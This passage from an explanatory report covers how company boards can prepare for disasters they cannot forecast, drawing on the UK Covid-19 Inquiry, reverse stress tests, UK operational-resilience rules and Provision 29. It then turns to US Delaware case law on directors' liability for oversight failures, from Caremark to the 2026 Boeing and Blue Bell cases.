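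Government support then made prepared and unprepared companies look more alike. Ding and colleagues found that cash and debt mattered less to share prices after governments announced they would buy corporate debt. On 24 March 2020, when US shares rose on news of the stimulus, the average company in Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample gained 9.2%, and companies with more long-term debt tended to gain more. Survival figures also don't distinguish companies that survived on public money from those that survived on their own savings. Preparation may therefore have been more valuable than these studies could detect.

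A more basic limitation is that share prices from early 2020 reflect what investors expected. If investors believed that cash would help, the shares of cash-rich companies would have held up whether or not they were right. Fahlenbrach and colleagues acknowledge that markets can overreact and underreact. Keno Theile, whose research on pandemic warnings also used share prices, told KLU that cause and effect could be judged only after companies had reported the full financial impact. Fung's study is better in this respect because it uses profits up to 2022, although its measure of the pandemic is zero before 2020 and could reflect other changes after that year.

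### What a convincing test would need

A better test would start with what companies did before 2020, such as whether they had rehearsed their continuity plans and whether the board had changed a decision because of a risk report. It would compare companies of similar size in the same industry and follow them for several years, counting bankruptcies, closures and job losses as well as profits. It would also record how much public money each company received. Most importantly, it would need some companies to have stronger oversight for reasons unrelated to the quality of their management.

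Laws can provide such a reason. After the financial crisis, the US Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. In 2006, 24 of 61 banks of that size already had one. Those 24 had no fewer bad loans than the others during the crisis, and the extreme falls in their share prices were no smaller. Banks that set up a committee only because of the law showed no reduction in risk by 2018.

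Banks that chose to set up a risk committee before 2010 had fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk they took, provided the committee's members had more expertise in risk. Banks that the law required to set one up showed no such benefit. This difference could arise because well-run banks both choose expert committees and make better loans. Alternatively, a committee may work only when the board wants it to, or the banks that had gone without one may have been simple enough not to need it. The sample is small and the evidence ends before the pandemic, so it can't rule out a modest benefit in 2020.

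### Outcomes or argument?

Companies' performance during the pandemic provides very little evidence that board risk oversight helps. There is good evidence that cash, low debt and the location of customers and suppliers mattered. One study of insurers found that a formal risk process also helped, but that result may be due to chance, and a few other studies have conflicting results. Pre-pandemic research by Christopher Ittner and Thomas Keusch, as described by INSEAD Knowledge, linked board oversight to the maturity of a company's risk management and to how much risk it took. Those findings are more closely related to outcomes, but they do not show that oversight helps a company survive a disaster.

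The rest of the case for risk oversight is argument rather than evidence, but the argument is reasonable. Executives have incentives to neglect rare disasters, so someone who doesn't share all of those incentives should ask how long the company could last without revenue, or how much of its business depends on one region. Both turned out to matter in 2020. Asking these questions takes a board almost no effort, so it doesn't need much proof before it starts. It should want more proof before it sets up an elaborate process, which can take time away from the questions. Chairs of bank risk committees interviewed in 2017 said that complying with regulations took up so much of their agenda that it limited their time for monitoring risk and advising management.

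## How can a board prepare for a disaster it cannot forecast?

A board can prepare for a disaster it cannot forecast by working out which losses would be fatal and arranging to survive them whatever the cause. For example, directors can ask how long the company could last without revenue, even if they don't know what would stop it. The alternative is to choose the most likely disaster and plan for it in detail, as the British government did before 2020.

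### Britain's plan for influenza

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019, people in the UK and abroad had widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world.

Officials had described each risk with a single worst-case scenario. In the 2019 national assessment, the scenario for an influenza pandemic had 820,000 deaths in the UK, while the scenario for any other new infectious disease had 200. Officials based the lower figure on SARS, which infected few people. As a result, nobody planned for a new disease other than influenza that could spread as widely as influenza. By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19.

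Nobody had updated the pandemic strategy since 2011. Its planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms, that 2.5% of those people would die, and that the government could do little to stop the virus from spreading. They therefore prepared to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks rather than to prevent them. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this was a bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for about 18 months by then and had reason to blame a doctrine he had inherited, but Hallett also listed the neglect of prevention among the strategy's major flaws.

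After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In early 2020, it used both to find and isolate carriers of COVID-19. South Korea too had prepared with a particular disease in mind, but its laboratories could test for others.

### Planning by consequence

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some "generic capabilities" are important in all of them. For a company, this means planning for a short list of losses instead of a long list of causes. The dishwasher maker's plan might look like this:

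| What the company loses | Some possible causes | What it can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Epidemic, strike, transport shutdown | Two people trained for every essential job |
| Sites | Fire, flood, closure by the government | An agreement to assemble elsewhere |
| Suppliers | Fire, bankruptcy, war, port closure | A second supplier in another region; spare pumps |
| Systems | Cyber attack, power failure | Offline backups; a way to take orders by phone |
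| Revenue | Lockdown, product recall, loss of a big customer | Cash; credit that the bank cannot cancel |

The company should also plan for at least two of these losses together, since a pandemic can cause all five.

The British government accidentally tested this approach. In 2019, it ran Operation Yellowhammer to prepare for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. It recruited about 15,000 extra staff, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about essential supply chains. Ministers told the inquiry that these preparations helped when the pandemic arrived, although they weren't made with disease in mind. The ministers were defending their own record, and Yellowhammer had also taken staff away from pandemic planning. Still, extra staff and medicines are useful in more than one kind of emergency.

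Planning by consequence can also become too vague. In 2014, the Welsh Government's corporate risk register named pandemic influenza as a hazard. By 2019, it covered every kind of civil emergency under the term "disruption event". Andrew Goodall, the top Welsh civil servant, admitted that the entries were "too generalised" and had probably given false assurance. A useful plan leaves the cause open but describes the loss precisely, such as a third of assembly workers being absent for three months.

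Some preparations depend on the cause. Masks, for example, do not help against a cyber attack. Hallett recommends keeping scenarios but using a wider range of them. A company can likewise use a range of scenarios to test its general preparations, and add specific preparations where it finds gaps.

### Working back from failure

In a reverse stress test, a company starts with its own failure and works back to the events that could cause it, instead of choosing an event and calculating the damage as in an ordinary stress test. UK regulators require banks and insurers to run reverse stress tests, but any company can run one with a spreadsheet.

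Suppose the dishwasher maker has to survive without help from the rest of its group. It sells $20 million of dishwashers a month. Each month it spends $12 million on parts and other costs that vary with sales, and $6 million on fixed costs such as wages, rent and interest. It has $15 million in cash and can borrow another $10 million from its bank.

1. **Define failure.** The directors decide that the company has failed when it cannot pay its wages and bills.
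2. **Calculate how much damage that would take.** With no sales, the company needs $6 million a month, so its $25 million lasts 4.2 months (25 ÷ 6). With half its usual sales, it is short by only $2 million a month and lasts 12.5 months.
3. **Look for anything that would bring failure closer.** The finance department reads the loan agreement and finds that the bank can cancel the credit after a loss-making quarter. Without it, the company has $15 million and lasts 2.5 months.
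4. **Work back to the causes.** Managers list what could stop sales for 2.5 months, such as a fire at the assembly plant, a cyber attack, a safety recall or a pandemic that closes both pump suppliers.
5. **Change something and repeat the calculation.** If the company negotiates credit that the bank cannot cancel, it is back to 4.2 months. Another $5 million in cash would extend that to five.

The risk register already listed a fire that would close the pump factory for three months, with a loss of $40 million. The entry didn't show that such a fire could have put the company out of business. The second supplier now protects the company against that fire, but not against the other causes in step 4. The most valuable discovery is the clause in the loan agreement, which no one would list as a disaster.

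The exercise is easy to do badly, because managers can choose an implausible cause, such as an asteroid strike, and report that the company is safe from anything less. Directors can prevent this by asking for the mildest event that would make the company fail. They should also ask whether the costs treated as fixed could be cut quickly, since the company would then last longer than the calculation suggests.

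### How long is too long?

The dishwasher maker already had a four-week limit on how long an assembly line could stand idle. UK financial regulators have turned the same idea into rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

Under the PRA's *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services*, a firm lists the services whose failure could endanger the firm, its policyholders or, for some firms, the UK's financial stability. It then sets an "impact tolerance" for each service, the most disruption it could accept. The tolerance always includes a length of time and can include a volume, such as the number of payments delayed.

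When a firm sets a limit on how long a service can be unavailable, it must assume that a disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability. A low likelihood score, which kept pandemics off many risk lists, then has no effect on the limit. To find the limit, managers can suppose that the service is unavailable for a day and judge the harm, then try longer periods until the harm becomes dangerous. If that happens after five days, the limit can be no longer than five days, and it must also hold at the busiest times.

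Next, the firm identifies the people, technology, buildings, information and outside suppliers that each service needs. It tests whether it could stay within the limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios and fixes what falls short. The limit still applies if the firm outsources the service. According to the PRA, boards should approve the list of services, the limits and the firm's self-assessment.

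A firm sets its limit without considering likelihood, but someone still decides which scenarios are likely enough to count as "plausible" and be tested. In 2019, a firm could have dismissed a global shutdown as implausible.

Firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish this work. A year later, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reported good progress, including investment in protected backups and standby data centres. It also acknowledged that many firms would find it hard to stay within their limits after a severe cyber attack or a major failure at a supplier. Firms have also had difficulty setting the limits. The FCA's earlier observations, also titled *Operational resilience*, found that limits varied widely and that firms gave little explanation of when harm to customers would become intolerable. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational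 resilience* (2026), notes that the FCA still wanted firms to identify both when consumers would be harmed and when the market would be.

This evidence comes from the firms' own assessments, as interpreted by a regulator that helped write the rules. It does not show whether firms now recover faster. But the method has an advantage over an ordinary risk register, because a firm has to consider harm to customers and the financial system as well as to itself.

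### Triggers

A company also has to act before it reaches its limit. Executives often delay because the early news is ambiguous and they don't want to close a plant unnecessarily. A board can reduce the delay by agreeing on triggers in advance. Each trigger needs a measurement, a threshold, a named person and an action with a deadline.

| Signal | Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pump deliveries | Ten days late | The head of procurement orders from the second supplier that day |
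| Cash plus available credit | Below $18 million (three months of fixed costs) | The chief executive suspends dividends and calls the board within two days |
| Staff absence at any site | 15% | The site manager moves trained staff to essential jobs |
| International health emergency | Declared by the World Health Organization | Managers test remote working and report to the board within a week |

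Management can decide not to take the action tied to a trigger, but it then has to explain the decision to the board, so it can't simply ignore the trigger.

The last trigger would have given useful warning in 2020, when the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January, 53 days before the UK's stay-at-home order of 23 March. But it had declared five other emergencies since 2009, for diseases including swine flu and Zika, and none of those outbreaks shut down the world economy. Hallett warns that repeated false alarms make people cynical about real ones. An early trigger should therefore lead to cheap action, and expensive steps such as closing a site should wait for a second signal.

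Triggers also work only for things the company measures. The board described by Tapestry Networks had thresholds, but its monthly charts missed a key factor. So any director or senior executive should be able to call an emergency meeting even when no trigger has been reached. People also need to know whom to call, and the PRA expects firms' plans to identify the decision makers and explain how to reach key staff, suppliers and regulators.

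### Drills and what happens afterwards

In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day drill in which more than 950 people rehearsed for an influenza pandemic. It found that the country's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The drill succeeded, because the government learned of the problem more than three years before COVID-19.

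By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was unfinished, according to Hallett. The officials in charge of it had gone a year without meeting. Exercise Alice, a smaller drill about MERS earlier in 2016, had produced 12 actions, but nobody was assigned to carry them out. Two of these were a briefing on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and officials completed neither.

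Cygnus also started too late for participants to practise stopping the first cases from spreading. Its scenario began in week seven of the response, according to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report*. A company's drill should begin on an ordinary morning with unclear news, because that is when managers have to decide whether to act.

The dishwasher maker could run a useful drill in half a day. The organiser announces that the ordering system is down, then that the backups are damaged, then that the finance chief is on a plane and unreachable. The directors have to decide whether to stop deliveries, who can speak to the bank and what to tell customers. An observer records how long each decision takes and what information is missing. Afterwards, each problem gets an owner and a deadline, and the board sees the unresolved ones at every meeting until all are fixed.

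Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and an action plan within six. She also wanted outsiders to challenge officials' assumptions. The UK ran its next large exercise, Pegasus, on three days in September and October 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) records that the imaginary disease was caused by a new enterovirus, neither influenza nor a coronavirus, and that participants dealt with its emergence, containment and later effects. The government expected the lessons to apply to many diseases, according to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), and planned a further phase on recovery for 2026.

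In March 2026, the UK government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with one based on capabilities, *Pandemic preparedness strategy building our capabilities*. The new strategy drew on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, but the full report was not due until winter 2026, more than a year after the three exercise days. The exercise's extra phase explains some of the delay, but the gap is still far longer than the three months Hallett recommended.

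### Cash and insurance

Cash is useful in almost any disaster, and the share prices of companies that held more of it fell less in early 2020. Holding cash also costs less than it seems to. If the dishwasher maker keeps an extra $5 million in the bank and earns four percentage points less on it than it would elsewhere, it gives up $200,000 a year. In return, it can survive about 25 more days without sales. However, cash cannot recover lost data or buy pumps that are unavailable.

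Insurance can cover a much larger loss for the same yearly cost, but only if the policy covers the cause of the loss. The best-known success is the Wimbledon tennis championships, whose organisers depend on one fortnight a year for nearly all their income. Cancellation was therefore an obvious loss to insure against, and after the SARS outbreak of 2003 they bought cover that included pandemics. They reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years, or $34 million in all, and recovered about $142 million after cancelling the 2020 tournament.

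The payout does not prove that the policy was a bargain when they bought it. The premium equals the average yearly payout if the chance of a claim is about 1.4% a year (2 ÷ 142), which is between the corrected historical estimate for a pandemic like COVID-19 (0.8%) and the estimate from simulations (2% to 3%). But an organiser that could not afford a cancelled tournament could sensibly have paid more than the average payout, because the purpose of insurance is to survive a bad year.

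Many other British businesses discovered in 2020 that they did not know what their insurance covered. Standard business interruption policies paid for lost income only after physical damage, such as a fire. Some had extra clauses covering an outbreak of disease near the premises or a closure by the authorities, and insurers disputed whether these applied to a national lockdown. The FCA brought a test case against eight insurers, and in January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled mostly for policyholders.

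Some policies covered disease within a certain distance, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that local cases had not caused a restaurant's loss, because it would have closed anyway due to cases elsewhere. The court rejected this because the government had imposed restrictions in response to all the cases in the country, and each case was an equal cause. A single case within the distance could therefore be enough to trigger cover.

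Policyholders had waited about ten months since the first lockdown for that answer, and the dishwasher maker would have run out of money in less than half that time. Before relying on a policy, a board should ask whether it pays when a site is closed but undamaged, and how quickly. The board may also find that pandemic cover is no longer available at a reasonable price, since many insurers excluded infectious diseases after 2020. An insurer can use premiums from thousands of customers to pay for one fire, but in a pandemic most of those customers claim at once.

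### When does preparation pay?

A board can compare the cost of a precaution with its benefit without knowing exactly how likely the disaster is. Suppose a company spends c a year on a measure that would reduce a loss of L by a fraction r. If p is the chance of the disaster in any one year, the measure saves p × r × L a year on average. It pays for itself if this is more than c, which means:

p > c / (rL)

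The invented company would lose $800 million in a pandemic, so a measure that cuts the loss by a quarter would save it $200 million. If the measure costs $2 million a year, it pays for itself on average when the chance of a pandemic is above 1% a year (2 ÷ 200). If it cuts the loss by only a tenth, the chance must be above 2.5% a year (2 ÷ 80).

Directors then only have to agree on whether the real chance is above or below the threshold. At the 1.5% a year assumed for this company, only the first version is worth its cost. At 0.8%, neither is. The value of r deserves as much debate as the probability, because it affects the threshold just as strongly and often comes from whoever wants to sell the measure.

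The rule also shows why planning by consequence is economical. Suppose the weaker measure would work equally well after a cyber attack, which has a 2% chance of happening each year, or the destruction of the main site, which has a 1% chance, and that either disaster would cost $800 million. If these two disasters and the pandemic are independent, the chance of at least one is about 4.4% a year, well above the 2.5% threshold. A board that considered only the pandemic would wrongly reject the measure.

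The rule fails when the loss would bankrupt the company. This company has $600 million of equity and could lose $800 million. Cutting the loss by a tenth leaves $720 million, which still bankrupts the company, so only its creditors benefit. Cutting it by a quarter leaves $600 million, which wipes out the equity. The company survives only if the cut is larger, such as 30%, which leaves a $560 million loss and $40 million of equity.

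Under the rule, going from 25% to 30% is worth $40 million, the same as any other five points. In fact, those five points also save everything the business is worth beyond the equity in its accounts, such as its trained staff, its customers and its future profits. Call this V. For a measure that makes the difference between failure and survival, the rule becomes:

p > c / (rL + V)

If V is $400 million, a $2 million measure that cuts the loss by 30% pays at any chance above 0.31% a year, compared with 0.83% under the simple rule. A board facing a fatal loss should therefore look for the combination of measures that gets the company past the point of survival, because several small improvements that fall short may do little for it. (Neither formula includes the cost to employees who lose their jobs, or to customers and towns that depend on the company.)

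### Endless lists, yearly bills and stale plans

Katharine Hammond, who ran the UK government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that planning for many pandemic scenarios would have needed more staff than it had. Companies have a similar problem because they can't plan for every possible disaster. But different disasters can cause the same losses, so a board can start with the loss that would put the company out of business soonest. It will still miss some things. Hallett accepted expert evidence that nobody could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of COVID-19.

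Cost is a better objection, because a company pays it every year and may never see a benefit. Some precautions fail the break-even test, and a board should turn them down. Others are very cheap compared with the loss they could reduce. Between 2009 and January 2020, the UK government committed about £3.8 million, or roughly £380,000 a year, to nine research projects designed to be kept on standby and started quickly in a new outbreak. Hallett cites an estimate that the pandemic will cost the government more than £376 billion. If the chance of such a pandemic is 1% each year, the projects would break even by reducing that cost by 0.01%.

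Even cheap preparations lose out to more urgent work. Since 2009, the UK's Cabinet Office has dealt with at least 32 emergencies that forced it to move resources between tasks. A board can set aside a small budget for resilience and require management to ask the board before spending it on something else.

Plans go out of date. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh". But some preparations last longer than others. A list of phone numbers may be wrong within months, while a stock of pumps or a firm credit agreement stays useful for years. This is a reason to keep the written plan short and to run drills that expose the parts that no longer work.

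### Asking boards to vouch for their controls

The UK now also expects boards to review their risk management and internal controls at least once a year, and to declare in the annual report whether the material controls were effective on the balance sheet date. They must also describe any that were not and what they are doing about them. These requirements are in Provision 29 of the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code, which listed companies must follow or explain why they have not. The controls include operational ones, so a board could count its backups or its continuity plan among them.

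The idea came from government reform proposals that followed two reviews in 2018 and 2019. CPIA's *Provision 29 and non legislative progress towards audit and corporate governance reform* (2026) explains that some of the changes came through the Code as new legislation became less likely. The provision applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, so companies have spent 2026 preparing for the first declarations, due in 2027.

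Companies had a lot of work to do. Hinks (2024), in *Only one in 10 companies have ‘good’ internal controls reporting*, reported that some companies did not mention internal controls in their annual reports. A year later, more than half of the 100 companies sampled for the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2025* mentioned the new provision. Some had carried out a dry run of the process behind the declaration, according to Conventus Law. The accounting firm review cited in Grant Thornton's *Provision 29 what to prioritise as first year reporting approaches* found that 45% of companies had only partially met the spirit of the provision, though they did not yet have to comply. Grant Thornton advises companies on such matters.

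The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* lets companies choose their own material controls, and most seem to have identified between 30 and 50. The FRC does not expect them to publish the list, and they do not need outside assurance. The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) on auditors adds that the auditor's opinion on the accounts does not cover the board's declaration. A control that failed in March but worked again by the end of December need not appear in the report unless the failure was already public.

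Provision 29 may still improve preparation, because directors who must sign a declaration are likely to ask for evidence that the backups work. It is less likely to help with a disaster nobody has considered. If a board has never thought about losing its main site, it has no control for that loss, and the declaration would not show that one is missing.

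## Can directors be held liable for a failure to prepare?

Provision 29 puts pressure on UK directors by making them sign a statement. In the United States, some of the pressure comes from shareholders, who can sue directors for failing to oversee a risk. These lawsuits rarely succeed. Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, and the claims that get past the first stage nearly always involve a company that was allegedly breaking the law.

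### Why Delaware matters

The duties of US directors depend on the state where the company is incorporated, wherever it does business. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), so judges there set the standard for most large companies. When Boeing's shareholders brought oversight claims in federal court in Virginia, where the company is headquartered, the judge dismissed them and wrote that Delaware's Court of Chancery was the more appropriate place for them.

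The usual lawsuit is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money they win goes to the company. Normally the board decides whether the company should sue. Shareholders can sue without the board's approval only if they give specific reasons why its members could not decide impartially, for example because most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Shareholders often begin by demanding the board's minutes and reports. Most oversight claims end when a judge finds the shareholders' reasons insufficient and dismisses the case before any witness has testified.

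### Two routes, both needing bad faith

In a Caremark claim, a plaintiff can allege that the board never made a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to it. Alternatively, the plaintiff can allege that the system existed, but directors consciously failed to monitor it or ignored serious warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

Suppose some of the dishwasher maker's machines catch fire in customers' kitchens. US law requires manufacturers to tell a federal agency about dangerous defects. If the board had no committee, schedule or procedure for learning of such defects, a shareholder could try the first route. If the directors learned that managers were hiding the fires from the agency but did nothing, the shareholder could try the second.

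Bad faith here means the directors knew they were not doing their job. The requirement comes from the difference between the duties of care and loyalty. Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have such a clause. But no charter can excuse disloyalty, and Delaware courts treat a conscious failure of oversight as disloyal. Neither ordinary carelessness nor gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness, meets this requirement, as the judge explained in the most recent Boeing case (Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

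Poor judgment about business risk has further protection. If the dishwasher maker's board refuses to pay for a second pump supplier and the only pump factory burns down, a court will not ask whether the decision was wise. Judges presume that the directors acted in good faith, partly because hindsight makes it hard to judge fairly how likely the fire had seemed. Directors have no such freedom about whether to obey the law. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling that business risks are "shades of gray" while legal compliance risks are "black and white". That overstates how clear regulations are, but it explains why the law protects a board that took a chance on a single supplier but would not protect it for choosing to risk breaking a safety rule.

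### From Caremark to SolarWinds

Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders sued the directors, then settled without the directors paying anything. When the Court of Chancery approved the settlement in 1996, it wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists, but that shareholders would find it extremely hard to win a claim that directors had failed to do so.

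The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions by customers who were running a Ponzi scheme. Shareholders sued the directors and lost, since the bank had a reasonable reporting system and the board had no warning that the system was failing. The court also held that a bad-faith failure of oversight breaches the duty of loyalty.

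For years afterwards, judges dismissed nearly every claim at the first stage. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made dismissal harder. In 2015, three people had died after eating Blue Bell Creameries ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Blue Bell had to recall all its products and came close to bankruptcy, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). The complaint alleged that managers had known of positive listeria tests, and that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems to it.

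Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Offers Guidance on Board Oversight Obligations* (2019) reports that the justices unanimously revived the case after the lower court dismissed it. A company that makes only ice cream depends entirely on its food being safe, so the board itself had to make an effort to monitor safety, and general talk about operations did not count as that effort.

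Later in 2019, the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a company with no drug on the market and one promising treatment for lung cancer. Clovis's managers did report to the board. The shareholders alleged that these reports showed managers were counting unconfirmed tumor responses, which broke the clinical trial's rules, and that the directors let the company publish the inflated results.

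The first Boeing case followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The court refused to dismiss it because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). The September 2021 ruling covered the directors but not the officers, as the directors noted in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. It was the largest settlement of a Delaware oversight case at the time, according to Romanek's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case*. Boeing also had to create a safety committee, put at least three directors with relevant expertise on its board and separate the jobs of chief executive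 and chair.

A later case concerned a disaster that began outside the company. Hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds' software, and the company passed it on to thousands of customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court later upheld the decision. Claims that survived had generally involved violations of law, and SolarWinds had not broken any law by being hacked, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* points out.

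Besides the absence of a broken law, the judge found that the shareholders had not shown bad faith under either of the ordinary routes to liability. He could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors were liable for ignoring a business risk in bad faith, but he did not have to decide whether a cyber attack could ever qualify, as King & Spalding explains.

### The Meta and Blue Bell trials

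None of these rulings decided whether directors had done anything wrong. At the first stage, a judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true, and companies usually settle if they lose there.

The case against Meta's directors got as far as trial. Shareholders alleged that the board had failed to make the company obey a federal privacy order, a failure that came to light after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled for $190 million on the second day, so it produced no ruling on what directors must do.

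Blue Bell's trial therefore became the first to finish. It opened on 24 February 2026, almost 11 years after the recall. The company's vice president of operations testified that tests had found possible listeria in 2011, and that Paul Kruse, then chief executive, stopped further testing and sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). Kruse, who had earlier pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over the outbreak, described monthly board meetings with detailed minutes and regular reviews of inspection reports (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026).

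The judge, Nathan Cook, pressed the company's leaders on what they had known and when, and seemed particularly interested in sanitation complaints from the US Army, a major customer (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026)). But a manager's knowledge does not automatically become the board's. If Kruse kept the test results from the other directors, that would be strong evidence against him and much weaker evidence that they acted in bad faith, unless they had deliberately avoided finding out.

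The final session, with expert witnesses, was set for 25 March. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though their testimony about the reporting system had "raised the court’s eyebrows". By early December 2026 there was no sign of a decision.

The case is unusual in other ways that limit its value as a guide. A committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the outbreak and decided to pursue the claims for the company, then returned the case to the shareholder's estate in 2024. The company also had little directors' insurance, which may be why the case did not settle as others have (Bloomberg Law, *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage*, 2026).

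### Boeing's second case

On 5 January 2024, a panel that fills an unused doorway blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely and eight people had minor injuries. Workers in Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets, and did not put the bolts back or record their removal. The shareholders sued again after the accident.

By then Boeing had the oversight system it had promised. Directors discussed safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders therefore could not argue that the board had no oversight system. They argued instead that directors had ignored reports they received, and described those reports over 95 pages of their complaint.

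Zurn dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. To count as a red flag, a warning must reach the directors and show clearly that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. The directors must consciously ignore it, and it must closely resemble the cause of the harm that follows. The reports failed this test for different reasons:

| What the reports told directors | Why it was not a red flag |
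|---|---|
| Boeing had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic | This was a business risk |
| The aviation regulator had sent letters and notices | Directors did not know that any concerned records of removed parts |
| Workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete, with no meaningful improvement by 2023 | Management was investigating the causes and retraining staff |
| Workers were leaving debris in aircraft | It had no connection with the missing bolts |

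The shareholders also argued that the board had set production targets the factory could not meet safely. They compared the case to that of Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly defied mine safety laws to save money. But Boeing's board had set no unlawful target, and management had delayed production increases when problems arose.

The law firms that welcomed the ruling have given too little attention to the second row of the table. Missing removal records were part of what went wrong in the factory. Directors learned from two annual reports that the regulator had taken formal action against Boeing, but nobody could show that they knew what the action was about. On this reasoning, a director who never asks what is in a regulator's letter is safer than one who asks, hears of a violation and does nothing. The safest course is to ask and then act, but the ruling gives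 directors little reason to ask.

Yim, Cohen and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. Regions' board knew of illegal practices and took a year and a half to end them, allegedly so that it could replace the revenue. The court allowed the claim, and accepted that several warnings might together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. The main difference between the cases is that Regions' board allegedly chose to let the violations continue, while Boeing's was still trying to fix its problems, with poor results.

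### Did the stricter standard reach ERM?

In April 2020, Peregrine wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that it "may be prudent to assume" that the Marchand version of the standard would apply to boards' oversight of enterprise risk management. Applying it that way would have exposed directors to liability for far more than breaches of the law.

| Company | Legal duty at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
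| Blue Bell | Food safety rules | Revived in 2019; tried in 2026 |
| Clovis | Clinical trial rules | Survived dismissal in 2019 |
| Boeing, first case | Aircraft safety rules | Survived; settled for $237.5 million |
| Cencora | Controls on opioid shipments | Survived; settled for $111 million |
| Meta | Privacy order | Survived; settled for $190 million |
| Regions Bank | Consumer protection law | Survived dismissal in 2025 |
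| SolarWinds | None | Dismissed in 2022 |
| Boeing, second case | Aircraft safety rules | Dismissed in 2026 |

These are prominent cases rather than a full count, but every claim that survived concerned a legal duty. Claims about drug regulation still survive. In September 2025, a Delaware court refused to dismiss one against the leaders of Teligent, a maker of generic medicines (Jenner & Block (2026), *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*). But in a 2026 ruling about the financial firm B. Riley, the Court of Chancery held that shareholders could not present a loss on a bad investment as a failure of oversight (Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*).

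The SolarWinds judge wrote in 2022 that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, and Zurn repeated the statement four years later. Peregrine's assumption was therefore wrong for most risks on a risk register, though it was sound for those that involve legal duties. He offered it as a precaution when no court had ruled the other way.

In 2023, the Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. A chief risk officer who hid evidence of lawbreaking from the board could now face a claim personally. The same court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had tried to deal with the problem.

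### Why pandemic claims fit badly

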